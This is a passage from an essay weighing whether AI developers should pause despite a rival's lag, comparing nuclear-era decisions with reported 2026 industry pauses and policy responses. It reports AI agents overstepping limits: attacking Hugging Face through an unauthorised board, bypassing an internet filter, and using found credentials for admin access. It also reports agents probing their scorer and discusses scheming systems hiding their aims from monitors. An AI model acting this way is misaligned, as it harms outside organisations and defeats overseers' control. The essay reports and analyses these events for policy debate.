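The two rules can lead to opposite decisions for a long time, even when the evidence is fairly good. Suppose executives use the unreliable probe from the earlier example, with the same 20% chance of misalignment before any test, and will stop only when they are 95% sure of misalignment. Four independent alarms would raise the probability to about 93%, so they would continue until the fifth. If they instead had to be 95% sure that the system was sound before continuing, a single alarm would stop them, and even with no alarms they would need two clean results. OpenBrain's committee has a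 handful of signs, not all of them independent, so under the first rule it could continue without anyone misreading the evidence.

Groves applied the cautious rule to the rival, disregarding a report of a German programme only once it had been explained away. Truman's advisers required only that the rival might succeed, and a committee of physicists could hardly prove that other physicists would fail at something the committee thought it could do itself. There is a good argument for this caution. If Hitler with an atomic bomb would have been catastrophic, even a small chance of it justified a large effort.

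But by the same argument, a small chance that one's own system will cause a catastrophe justifies a large effort to avoid it. When OpenBrain's executives make the rival-lag argument, they hold the two threats to different standards. They act on the threat from DeepCent without asking anyone to prove that China would win or what it would do with the victory, but they require proof of the threat from Agent-4 before taking it into account. The break-even formula requires a probability for both threats, which at least makes the double standard visible.

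### How often the rival was really close

The essay *Are you really in a race?* uses two of these cases, the German bomb and the missile gap, to argue that brilliant and well-meaning people twice joined a sprint against a totalitarian rival that was not sprinting. Both examples are accurate, but American analysts in this period also underestimated rivals at times.

| Estimate | What it said | What happened |
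|---|---|---|
| Compton, 1942 | Germany could be using atomic bombs in 1943 | Germany never built one |
| Groves, after the war | The Soviet Union would need 20 to 30 years for an atomic bomb | Four years after Hiroshima |
| General Advisory Committee, 1949 | A Soviet hydrogen bomb was not certain within ten years | First thermonuclear test in under four |
| Intelligence estimate, 1959 | 140 to 200 Soviet missiles on launchers by mid-1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, as estimated that September |

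The Nuclear Museum says that Truman, like Groves, expected the Soviet Union to take decades to build an atomic bomb, and that many of the leading Manhattan Project physicists expected it to take at least five years. Some scientists and officials were more accurate, and Arneson told WGBH that there had been sensible forecasts of a Soviet test at about the time it came. Groves later said he had thought the Russians had no uranium, but he had forgotten the mines they controlled in Czechoslovakia. Arneson's explanation was that Americans liked to imagine the Soviets as clumsy, "a bunch of bearded Bolsheviks."

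Fear does not always lead people to overestimate a rival. A sceptic who discounted every alarming estimate would have been right about Hitler's bomb but badly wrong about Stalin's. Compton, who assumed the Germans were just like his own side, and Groves, who assumed the Soviets were nothing like it, were both guessing about something they could have tried to find out.

Both exaggerated threats took a long time to correct. British intelligence dismissed the German programme as a threat more than a year before Groves did. The official estimate took seventeen months to accept something close to the analysts' report that the Soviet Union had one missile site. Most estimates put China's present lag in AI at four to ten months. If a mistake about that lag took as long to correct, the lead might be gone, or the dangerous system built, before anyone agreed on how close China had been.

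### When the fear was justified

The argument for continuing has its best historical support in the years after 1945. The Soviet Union built atomic and hydrogen bombs quickly, and it broke a treaty it had promised to safeguard. Arneson thought that Soviet physicists had kept pace with the Americans until the German invasion stopped them for about two years, and doubted that they needed much help from spies afterwards. If the United States had given up nuclear weapons in 1945 because it had a comfortable lead, it would have lost that lead within four years, a risk few people would want to have taken with Stalin.

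The Soviets may have hurried partly in response to the American bomb. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, predicted this in a memorandum to Truman that Arneson read out in his interview. Stimson wrote that the United States would set off "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character" unless it invited the Soviets into a partnership. If he was right, the fear of a Soviet bomb was partly self-fulfilling, and the Soviet Union's actual pace cannot show how fast it would have moved otherwise. Arneson, after two years of listening to Soviet refusals at the United Nations, did not think international control had ever had a chance. Nobody can now test either view, because no American president made the offer Stimson had in mind.

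Even a justified fear of a rival did not always require building the weapon. Acheson's remark about disarming by example was a good answer to the majority of the committee, who wanted an unconditional American promise. It is a weaker answer to Fermi and Rabi, who proposed a pledge that other countries would join, and instruments would probably have detected a breach. Truman asked only one question, which did not address the difference between the two proposals.

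### What restraint cost

Because leaders so rarely stopped, the consequences of stopping are mostly conjecture. If NASA had delayed Challenger, it would have had to wait some days for warmer weather. The United States did give up its biological weapons, which left the Soviet Union with an arsenal the United States lacked. This was a serious danger, but it never put Moscow in a stronger position than Washington, since American nuclear weapons deterred a biological attack as well as a nuclear one.

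The United States took 33 months to get from Truman's decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb to its first test. If it had waited until the Soviet test of August 1953 to start and then taken just as long, it would have had its own device in about May 1956, about six months after the Soviet Union tested a bomb whose design put no limit on its yield. This rough estimate is probably pessimistic, because it assumes that the Soviet timetable would have stayed the same and that American scientists would have learned nothing useful while they waited.

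The scientists and the generals would have disagreed about what those six months meant, even if they had accepted the same forecast of the gap. William Foster, the acting secretary of defence, wrote in a letter published by the State Department that it would be "disastrous" if the Russians were first to have a hundred or so deliverable hydrogen bombs. The committee thought a large atomic stockpile would have kept the country safe in the meantime.

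Oppenheimer's committee and Nixon could both point to a powerful weapon that the country would still have. A leader that shelved its best AI system would need an equivalent, such as an older model good enough to defend its networks or a large reserve of computing power, and might not have one. This difference is the biggest weakness in using the nuclear cases to argue that an AI developer should stop.

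### How far the comparison goes

Five cases are too few to support a statistical claim, and these five are famous partly because something went wrong. Even if the four estimates in the table were a random sample, two exaggerations out of four would be compatible with a true rate of exaggeration anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The sample isn't random, because people write histories of false alarms and disasters but rarely of launches that managers quietly postponed or estimates that turned out about right. Readers of those histories also know how each story ended, which makes the correct advice look more obvious than it was. For example, when Groves refused to rule out a German bomb, he could not know that the captured laboratories would contain so little.

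The deeper difference is that an AI might try to escape human control. An atomic bomb can explode by accident, but it can't do that. For Truman, having the hydrogen bomb was protection against the Soviet one, and the danger was what people might later do with either. worldspiritsockpuppet's *AI as a Trojan horse race* compares AI developers to cities racing to bring wooden horses inside their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If they contain soldiers, hurrying only makes a city fall sooner.

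The Challenger launch is a closer parallel to the AI race than the arms races are, because the danger was in the machine NASA was about to use, and beating a rival would not have made its O-rings safer. But O-rings can't conceal a fault, as an AI system might, and after the shuttle was lost, investigators could find the fault and engineers could redesign the joint before anyone flew again.

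## What AI companies have written and done after warning signs

AI companies began making promises about how they would handle a dangerous system years before they had one. Some of these promises depend on what rivals do. In 2026, the companies had real incidents to respond to.

### Promises about rivals

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised the opposite of what the rival-lag argument recommends. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was value-aligned, and it seems very unlikely to reach that conclusion about a laboratory answerable to the Chinese Communist Party. The promise also covers only a rival that is about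 to win, so OpenBrain, which is ahead, could have made the same promise and still kept Agent-4 running.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs at each level of danger. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase it. It would also announce the adjustment and stay more cautious than the rival.

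This clause applies when a rival is careless, so OpenAI could not use it just because a competitor was two months behind. Its reasoning is strongest for misuse, because criminals can choose the least protected model, and strict safeguards on one model achieve less once a rival has released another without them. The reasoning is weak for misaligned systems, since a second system that escapes control adds its own danger. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may not last.

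Anthropic made a stronger commitment in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, promising to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures failed to keep up with its models. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. In the October 2024 version, it added that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same danger level without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

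Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge to pause. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This made the second premise of the rival-lag argument, that the rival is close behind, a condition in the policy. In June Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, called this offer "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

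Anthropic's change is reasonable for a company considering its own position. If it is level with its rivals, pausing alone might only let a less careful company take its place. But the rule requires a company to pause only when it would lose little by doing so. If every company followed the same rule, none would have to pause in a close race, which is when the danger is greatest in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

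### OpenAI from July to November

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and published its findings on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

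On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest danger level in its framework, in its next model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI classed Astra as critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, in a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

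OpenAI also used the time to make repairs. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, says OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to security. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI restarted because the repairs were good enough or because it no longer wanted to wait. The outside testers mentioned earlier also couldn't tell OpenAI whether Astra was safe.

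OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a stricter standard on 14 September, when he said the company now wrote a *safety case* before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an explicit argument that something is safe enough to go ahead with. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him as saying "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Later that month he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that people would stay in control of it. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Thiokol's engineers did before NASA and their managers reversed that burden.

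Six days after Altman's statement, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter that limited which internet addresses it could reach and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. On 21 September the company published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which still included building an automated AI researcher among its goals. The next day it unveiled a new model, GPT-6 Sol.

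By 25 September OpenAI had announced a much wider pause. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust traced the pause to the 20 September incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

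*Inference* means running a trained model, so OpenAI had stopped both training its best systems and using them as agents. This is close to what OpenBrain's safety team asks for in *AI 2027*. A few days later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it.

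OpenAI wrote about the September pause again on 30 November. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI said the pause had set it back competitively and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to comparable standards. OpenAI had therefore stopped despite feeling the pressure that the rival-lag argument describes.

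### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic's longest delay began before any of these incidents. It kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June because Mythos was dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. He must have meant mostly a lead in public releases, because Anthropic could keep improving its models internally while it held Mythos back.

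Anthropic then found that its own models had attacked outsiders. It disclosed the break-ins on 30 July and traced them to badly configured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), citing Anthropic's stock-market prospectus, reports that in one case a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed system settings. The UK's AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, in 10 of 122 test runs in late July.

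Anthropic said in a 31 August post that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, minutes before OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, with Mythos restricted to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," said Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research.

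On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of security and alignment than the company could then meet, so it postponed the start "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (passage reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse.

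Amodei says that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one caused the delay. The delay is therefore an example of a company slowing down as a precaution, not responding to a warning sign.

Meta and Google did less than OpenAI and Anthropic, which slowed parts of their work. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cites that delay and implies that the industry doesn't need a joint slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, although one of its executives had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". These accounts show that an American rival kept up its releases while OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, but not that it ignored a warning sign, because nothing in them links the Gemini releases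 to one at Google.

| Company | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Competition mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos's hacking ability | General release | February to June | Lost part of its lead |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Training for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks, and until 28 August | None reported |
| Anthropic | Break-ins during evaluations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training | None reported |
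| Meta | Safety and security concerns | Release of a Muse model | Not reported | None reported |
| OpenAI | Agents evading controls | Training, evaluation and tool use of the best models | From late September until it had more safeguards | Competitive cost and rivals' unknown standards |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeding its limits | October release | Shelved | None reported |
| Anthropic | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | American and Chinese rivals |

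### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He compares studying control with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly due to AI helping to build AI.

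The other was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents that is just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He wants every leading company to act as if the attack had happened to it. In the break-even formula, this means treating a rival's warning sign as evidence about *R*, Anthropic's own risk, as well as *Q*. Someone who saw the attack only as proof of OpenAI's carelessness might have concluded that Anthropic should hurry.

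His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and limits, and governments would then seek an agreement with China. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the last step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

China matters most in the second step. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei acknowledges the American lead limits how far democratic countries can slow down on their own. He estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. But he writes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. If each month of slowing shortened the lead by a month, the US would lose its whole lead before gaining 18 months, the middle of that range.

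The numbers are consistent only if China slows too, the lead grows, or the US loses less than a month of lead for each month of slowing. If it lost half a month (*c* = 0.5), as in one of the earlier examples, the US could slow for one to two years before using up a lead of six to 12 months. Amodei wants to lengthen the lead through chip controls and a crackdown on distillation.

The US can both slow down and widen its lead if it uses the extra lead for safety, though a writer in The New Indian Express thinks Amodei leaves a tension between the two aims unresolved. The writer's better objection uses a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model's case with the worst behavior, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. This pattern ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not when its chip supply is cut. Yet Amodei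 writes three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He sees no reason to assume the US would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all three.

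In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of this kind, with an exemption for safety work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), rather than limit companies' computing power, Amodei would prefer to forbid them to train or use models above a set capability without matching safeguards.

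According to the AI newsletter thezvi, Amodei argues in this essay that the US has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In September he had presented the US lead mainly as a limit on slowing down, but here he also presents it as a reason the US can slow down.

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if he discovered that AI could not be built safely, but Zvi Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. In 2023 Anthropic tied a pause to written procedures, so outsiders could at least argue about whether it had broken its word. The new promise depends on what the company's leaders believe. In *AI 2027*, the leaders of the fictional company OpenBrain come to believe that its AI, Agent-4, is misaligned only if somebody slows down to investigate.

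### OpenAI's reply and the employees' letter

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They think it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limit would rise as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

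The argument for shared standards is that if all the leading companies had to meet the same requirements, a careful company would not fall behind careless competitors. But OpenAI does not say who would enforce the standards or what part governments would play.

OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. InfoCom reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that different labs' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not measure gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay under a perplexity limit while its models became much more capable. OpenAI has published figures, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

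In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about automated AI research. According to IFP, they wanted the US government to build the capacity to pace this research through international coordination. They were asking for the ability to slow down later, not for an immediate pause. The letter is some evidence that people inside the companies want restraint too, though they may not vote to stop their own project when a rival is close. At Los Alamos, only one scientist left when the German threat disappeared.

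### How much the pauses cost

The sceptics' most practical objection is that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay, because outsiders did not see the original November date and will not see when pretraining starts. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic may have finished pretraining some models and be using its computers for the next stage of their training. Another replied that an employee would expose such a trick now that Amodei had made the claim so publicly.

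Tech Trenches gives a better reason to think the delay is real. Anthropic had already disclosed it on 26 October in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The company said it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It listed this among its risk factors and warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Freedom Bunker adds that the prospectus describes a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier.

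Investors therefore first learned of the delay as a commercial risk, and the public learned of it 11 days after the shares began trading, as an example of responsible leadership. The two accounts don't conflict, since a precaution can be both. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's announcement. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise can't show how investors judged the delay, but it gives no sign that they expected a six-week delay to seriously harm the company.

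The delay probably set Anthropic back less than its length suggests. In a note to the essay, Amodei says that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, though not nearly all of it. As noted earlier, Lifland estimated that delaying one large run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, Anthropic gave up very little of its lead and gained little time before more dangerous models arrive. The transfer of staff may matter more. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from building capabilities to alignment and security, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

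METR's review of Anthropic suggests that a full pause now means losing more progress than a pause of the same length once did. METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to three times. At double the speed, stopping all work for six weeks would lose as much progress as stopping for 12 weeks would have before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of this on trust too.

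In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises a different objection, which applies even if Amodei is sincere. In September Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf doubts that such a company should be trusted to regulate itself. A leader also benefits if everyone slows down together, because it keeps its lead. The proposal could still be right, but Amodei's support for it is weak evidence that Anthropic would give anything up.

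Sceptics can also point to Anthropic's lobbying. In October, a draft bill it had been promoting in Congress became public. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model. The department would have had to show an immediate danger that the model would cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or seriously injure over 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules. After criticism, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change that part, and six weeks later Amodei was arguing that states should be free to go further than federal law.

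Other pauses were more clearly costly. OpenAI gave up the planned release of a flagship model, and Anthropic kept Mythos off the market for four months. Even these decisions had commercial advantages, since a model that attacks customers or government websites can bring lawsuits and new laws. Anthropic's delay also protects its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. So the record supports only the claim that companies will stop some work for weeks or months when the danger also threatens their business.

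Evaluators embedded in an AI company could check whether it has really paused. With an employee's access, they could see when a training run starts and which jobs use a new model during the 14-day wait. Anthropic and OpenAI have both let evaluators in, but according to the blog thezvi, they have given less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Competition therefore also makes a pause harder to confirm, because the secrets a company keeps from its rivals are hidden from evaluators too.

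### American rivals and China

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, six weeks is almost half of an American company's lead over its nearest domestic rival. It is an eighth to a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead over China. A company that measures delays against its lead will therefore use up its lead over American competitors before its lead over China.

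The companies' behaviour fits a race between domestic rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic launched models within minutes of each other in September and published their proposals on the same day in November. Both proposals call for common rules for AI companies. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that these two companies dominate the frontier, and that China is too far behind for a Western slowdown to threaten their position. Companies asking Washington for help also have a reason to talk about China, because officials care more about a national lead than about one firm's market share. It is therefore telling that Amodei mentions domestic rivals first and China in brackets when he explains why six weeks matter.

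Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley, sets out the case for continuing to race against a domestic rival. If things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when another leading company does, then stopping alone would make a bad outcome more likely. In the break-even formula, *R* is 0.20 and *Q* is 0.40, and *h* might be close to zero for a rival under the same laws. The argument is sound against a permanent exit but much weaker against a delay. A short pause that cut Anthropic's risk from 20% to 18% would be worthwhile as long as the chance of permanently losing the lead was below about 9%.

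China is a large part of why Amodei rejects an outright pause, and it limits how much he thinks democracies can slow down. The 1,300 employees also asked for international coordination, which suggests that many of them thought rules for American companies would not be enough.

The risk of theft can make a close rival a reason to wait rather than continue. Anthropic's six-week delay was mainly meant to guard the weights of a model it had not yet trained. An American company that trains a model before it can protect it from Chinese hackers may help the rival it wants to outrun. In *AI 2027*, for example, DeepCent is close behind partly because China stole Agent-2.

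### How a scheming system would differ

The 2026 incidents were warning signs in the full sense, because AI systems repeatedly did things that their developers had not authorised and did not want. But they differed from OpenBrain's evidence about Agent-4, because nobody had to infer from a probe that something might be wrong. METR could read thousands of messages from the Hugging Face attack, and the agents seem to have been trying to understand their scorer better. Anthropic traced its break-ins to evaluations that it had set up badly.

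When a company knows what went wrong, it can end a pause once the fault is fixed. Engineers can repair a filter, separate the agents properly and test whether the same escape still works. If the company suspects that a system is hiding its aims, good behaviour after a repair is weak evidence that the problem is gone, as in the race ending of *AI 2027*, where a little retraining makes the warning signs go away. The company then can't say whether it needs two weeks or two years, and a close rival makes such an open-ended pause much harder to accept than one with a list of repairs. The companies' willingness to stop in 2026 is therefore little guide to what they would do about a system like Agent-4.

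GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest case. OpenAI shelved the model's release because of how it behaved in tests, before it had done comparable harm outside them. But testers could see the model exceed its limits, and a scheming system would try to hide such behavior.

Later warnings may be less clear. In November Brockman said that reading a model's written reasoning could become a less effective check, because advanced models may do more of their computation without writing it out. Developers would then have to rely more on probes and odd patterns in test results. OpenBrain's committee splits 6–4 over this kind of evidence.

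## How governments weigh a slowdown against the lead over China

Anthropic and OpenAI can't enforce common rules on each other, so a slowdown depends largely on whether governments would accept one. American officials have faced that question repeatedly since 2025, and most of their answers have been about China.

### What American officials have said

In May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance whether the US government could pause AI if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who said he had read *AI 2027*, replied that he didn't know. He wondered whether China would pause too, and feared that if it didn't, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

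Vance treated China's response as an open question. By September 2026 Bessent was certain that China would not pause. Washington had not offered China a joint pause in the meantime, so Bessent had no new test of Chinese intentions to rely on.

Amodei's call to slow down on 12 September drew quick replies. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, cites a Reuters report that Trump compared AI's critics to "very negative forces" the next day. Asked whether the industry should slow down, Trump said that America was ahead of China and should stay there. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reports that a day later he said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". According to Reuters, as cited by Qi, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that a moratorium would make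 the US lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

Trump's reason for continuing was that the US was ahead, while Johnson's was that it could fall behind. OpenBrain's leaders use both reasons in turn. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, Trump said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

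Trump gave a fuller answer on *60 Minutes* on 8 November, five days after his party lost the midterm elections. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that, when asked whether the US should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China, he said "I don't mind guardrails" but did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second position". Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026) names Douthat as the interviewer and quotes Trump as putting China "one year behind us". Trump also thought the risk was much less real than people say. In September he had told a technology conference by phone that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

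Someone who thinks the danger is small has little reason to slow down, whether China is a month or five years behind. Trump's doubts about the danger could therefore explain his position on their own.

When Douthat asked who would manage the risk, Trump named the Justice Department. He said it had told the head of a big AI company to "get ready to go to jail" over something bad involving AI, but he wouldn't say who or what. Such a threat might deter an executive from misusing a system, but it is a poor way to handle misalignment. A developer whose model deceives it may have broken no law, and fear of prosecution would give the company a reason to keep quiet about the deception.

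### The accord and the law

On 29 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump at the White House. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and mostly about measures such as internal and external safety audits, although the accord leaves room for regulation later. It gives nobody the legal power to make a company stop using a system, even if an auditor finds signs that the system is misaligned.

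The administration has also rejected mandatory licensing of new models before release as a way of getting that power. Executive Order 14409 rules it out, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, though the order includes measures on national security risks.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills in September to ban superintelligence. The Standard reports that the House version would also pause the development of any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The length of the pause would not depend on how far behind China was. As described, the ban on fine-tuning would stop a developer from retraining a faulty model,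 unless the final text made an exception for repairs.

Neither bill has become law. Two other senators had narrower proposals, John Kennedy for an AI kill switch and Josh Hawley for safety rules. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect any of the three to advance.

The November elections improved the prospects for such bills. In January, Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even if all the Democrats voted to override, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to join them.

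Congress may act on chips before it acts on the bills that would use some of the American lead for safety, which are stuck in committee. Lau and colleagues describe a push by both parties to put tighter export controls on chips into the year-end defence bill. Those controls would lengthen the lead, and they have the best chance of any AI measure of passing soon.

### What Chinese officials and state media have said

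Xi has spoken about safeguards more readily than Trump has. He urged them at the White House on 24 September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control", according to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump told the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, but added that "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

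Xi's words require little sacrifice from China. They do not commit any Chinese company to slow down, and a country that is behind gains when the leading country holds back. Gao Wen insisted in December that "development is paramount", which suggests that at least some of Beijing's advisers would resist a limit on Chinese developers.

Chinese officials and state media have reacted with suspicion to American companies' calls to slow down. On 14 September a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in reply to a question about Amodei's essay. In Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Zhang Xiaorong, who runs a technology research institute in Beijing, says the leading companies want to turn a short-term technical lead into lasting barriers for everyone else. In support, the article quotes David Sacks, Trump's former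 AI czar, who had called the proposal "a regulatory capture". Sacks and China's state press agreed about Amodei's motives, although they want opposite outcomes.

They have a point, because Amodei's plan would tighten chip controls on China while asking China to join the slowdown later. But Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert quoted in Qi's article, said on 16 September that no company would actually slow down and that each wanted the others to do so. His prediction failed quickly, as OpenAI had paused training of its best models by 25 September.

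The failed prediction matters for diplomacy. If Chinese officials read every American appeal for caution as an attempt to hold China back, another essay will not persuade them. They might take more notice if an American company stopped work at a visible sacrifice, especially if Washington did not tighten chip controls in the same week. That response would be consistent with Chen's article, also in Global Times, which argues that declaring a winner would not make the shared risks of AI disappear.

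### Whether Beijing is racing towards superintelligence

In *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), Thompson writes that he often hears people in AI argue that "we can't slow down" because "China won't slow down", and that many of them first tell him they are not China experts.

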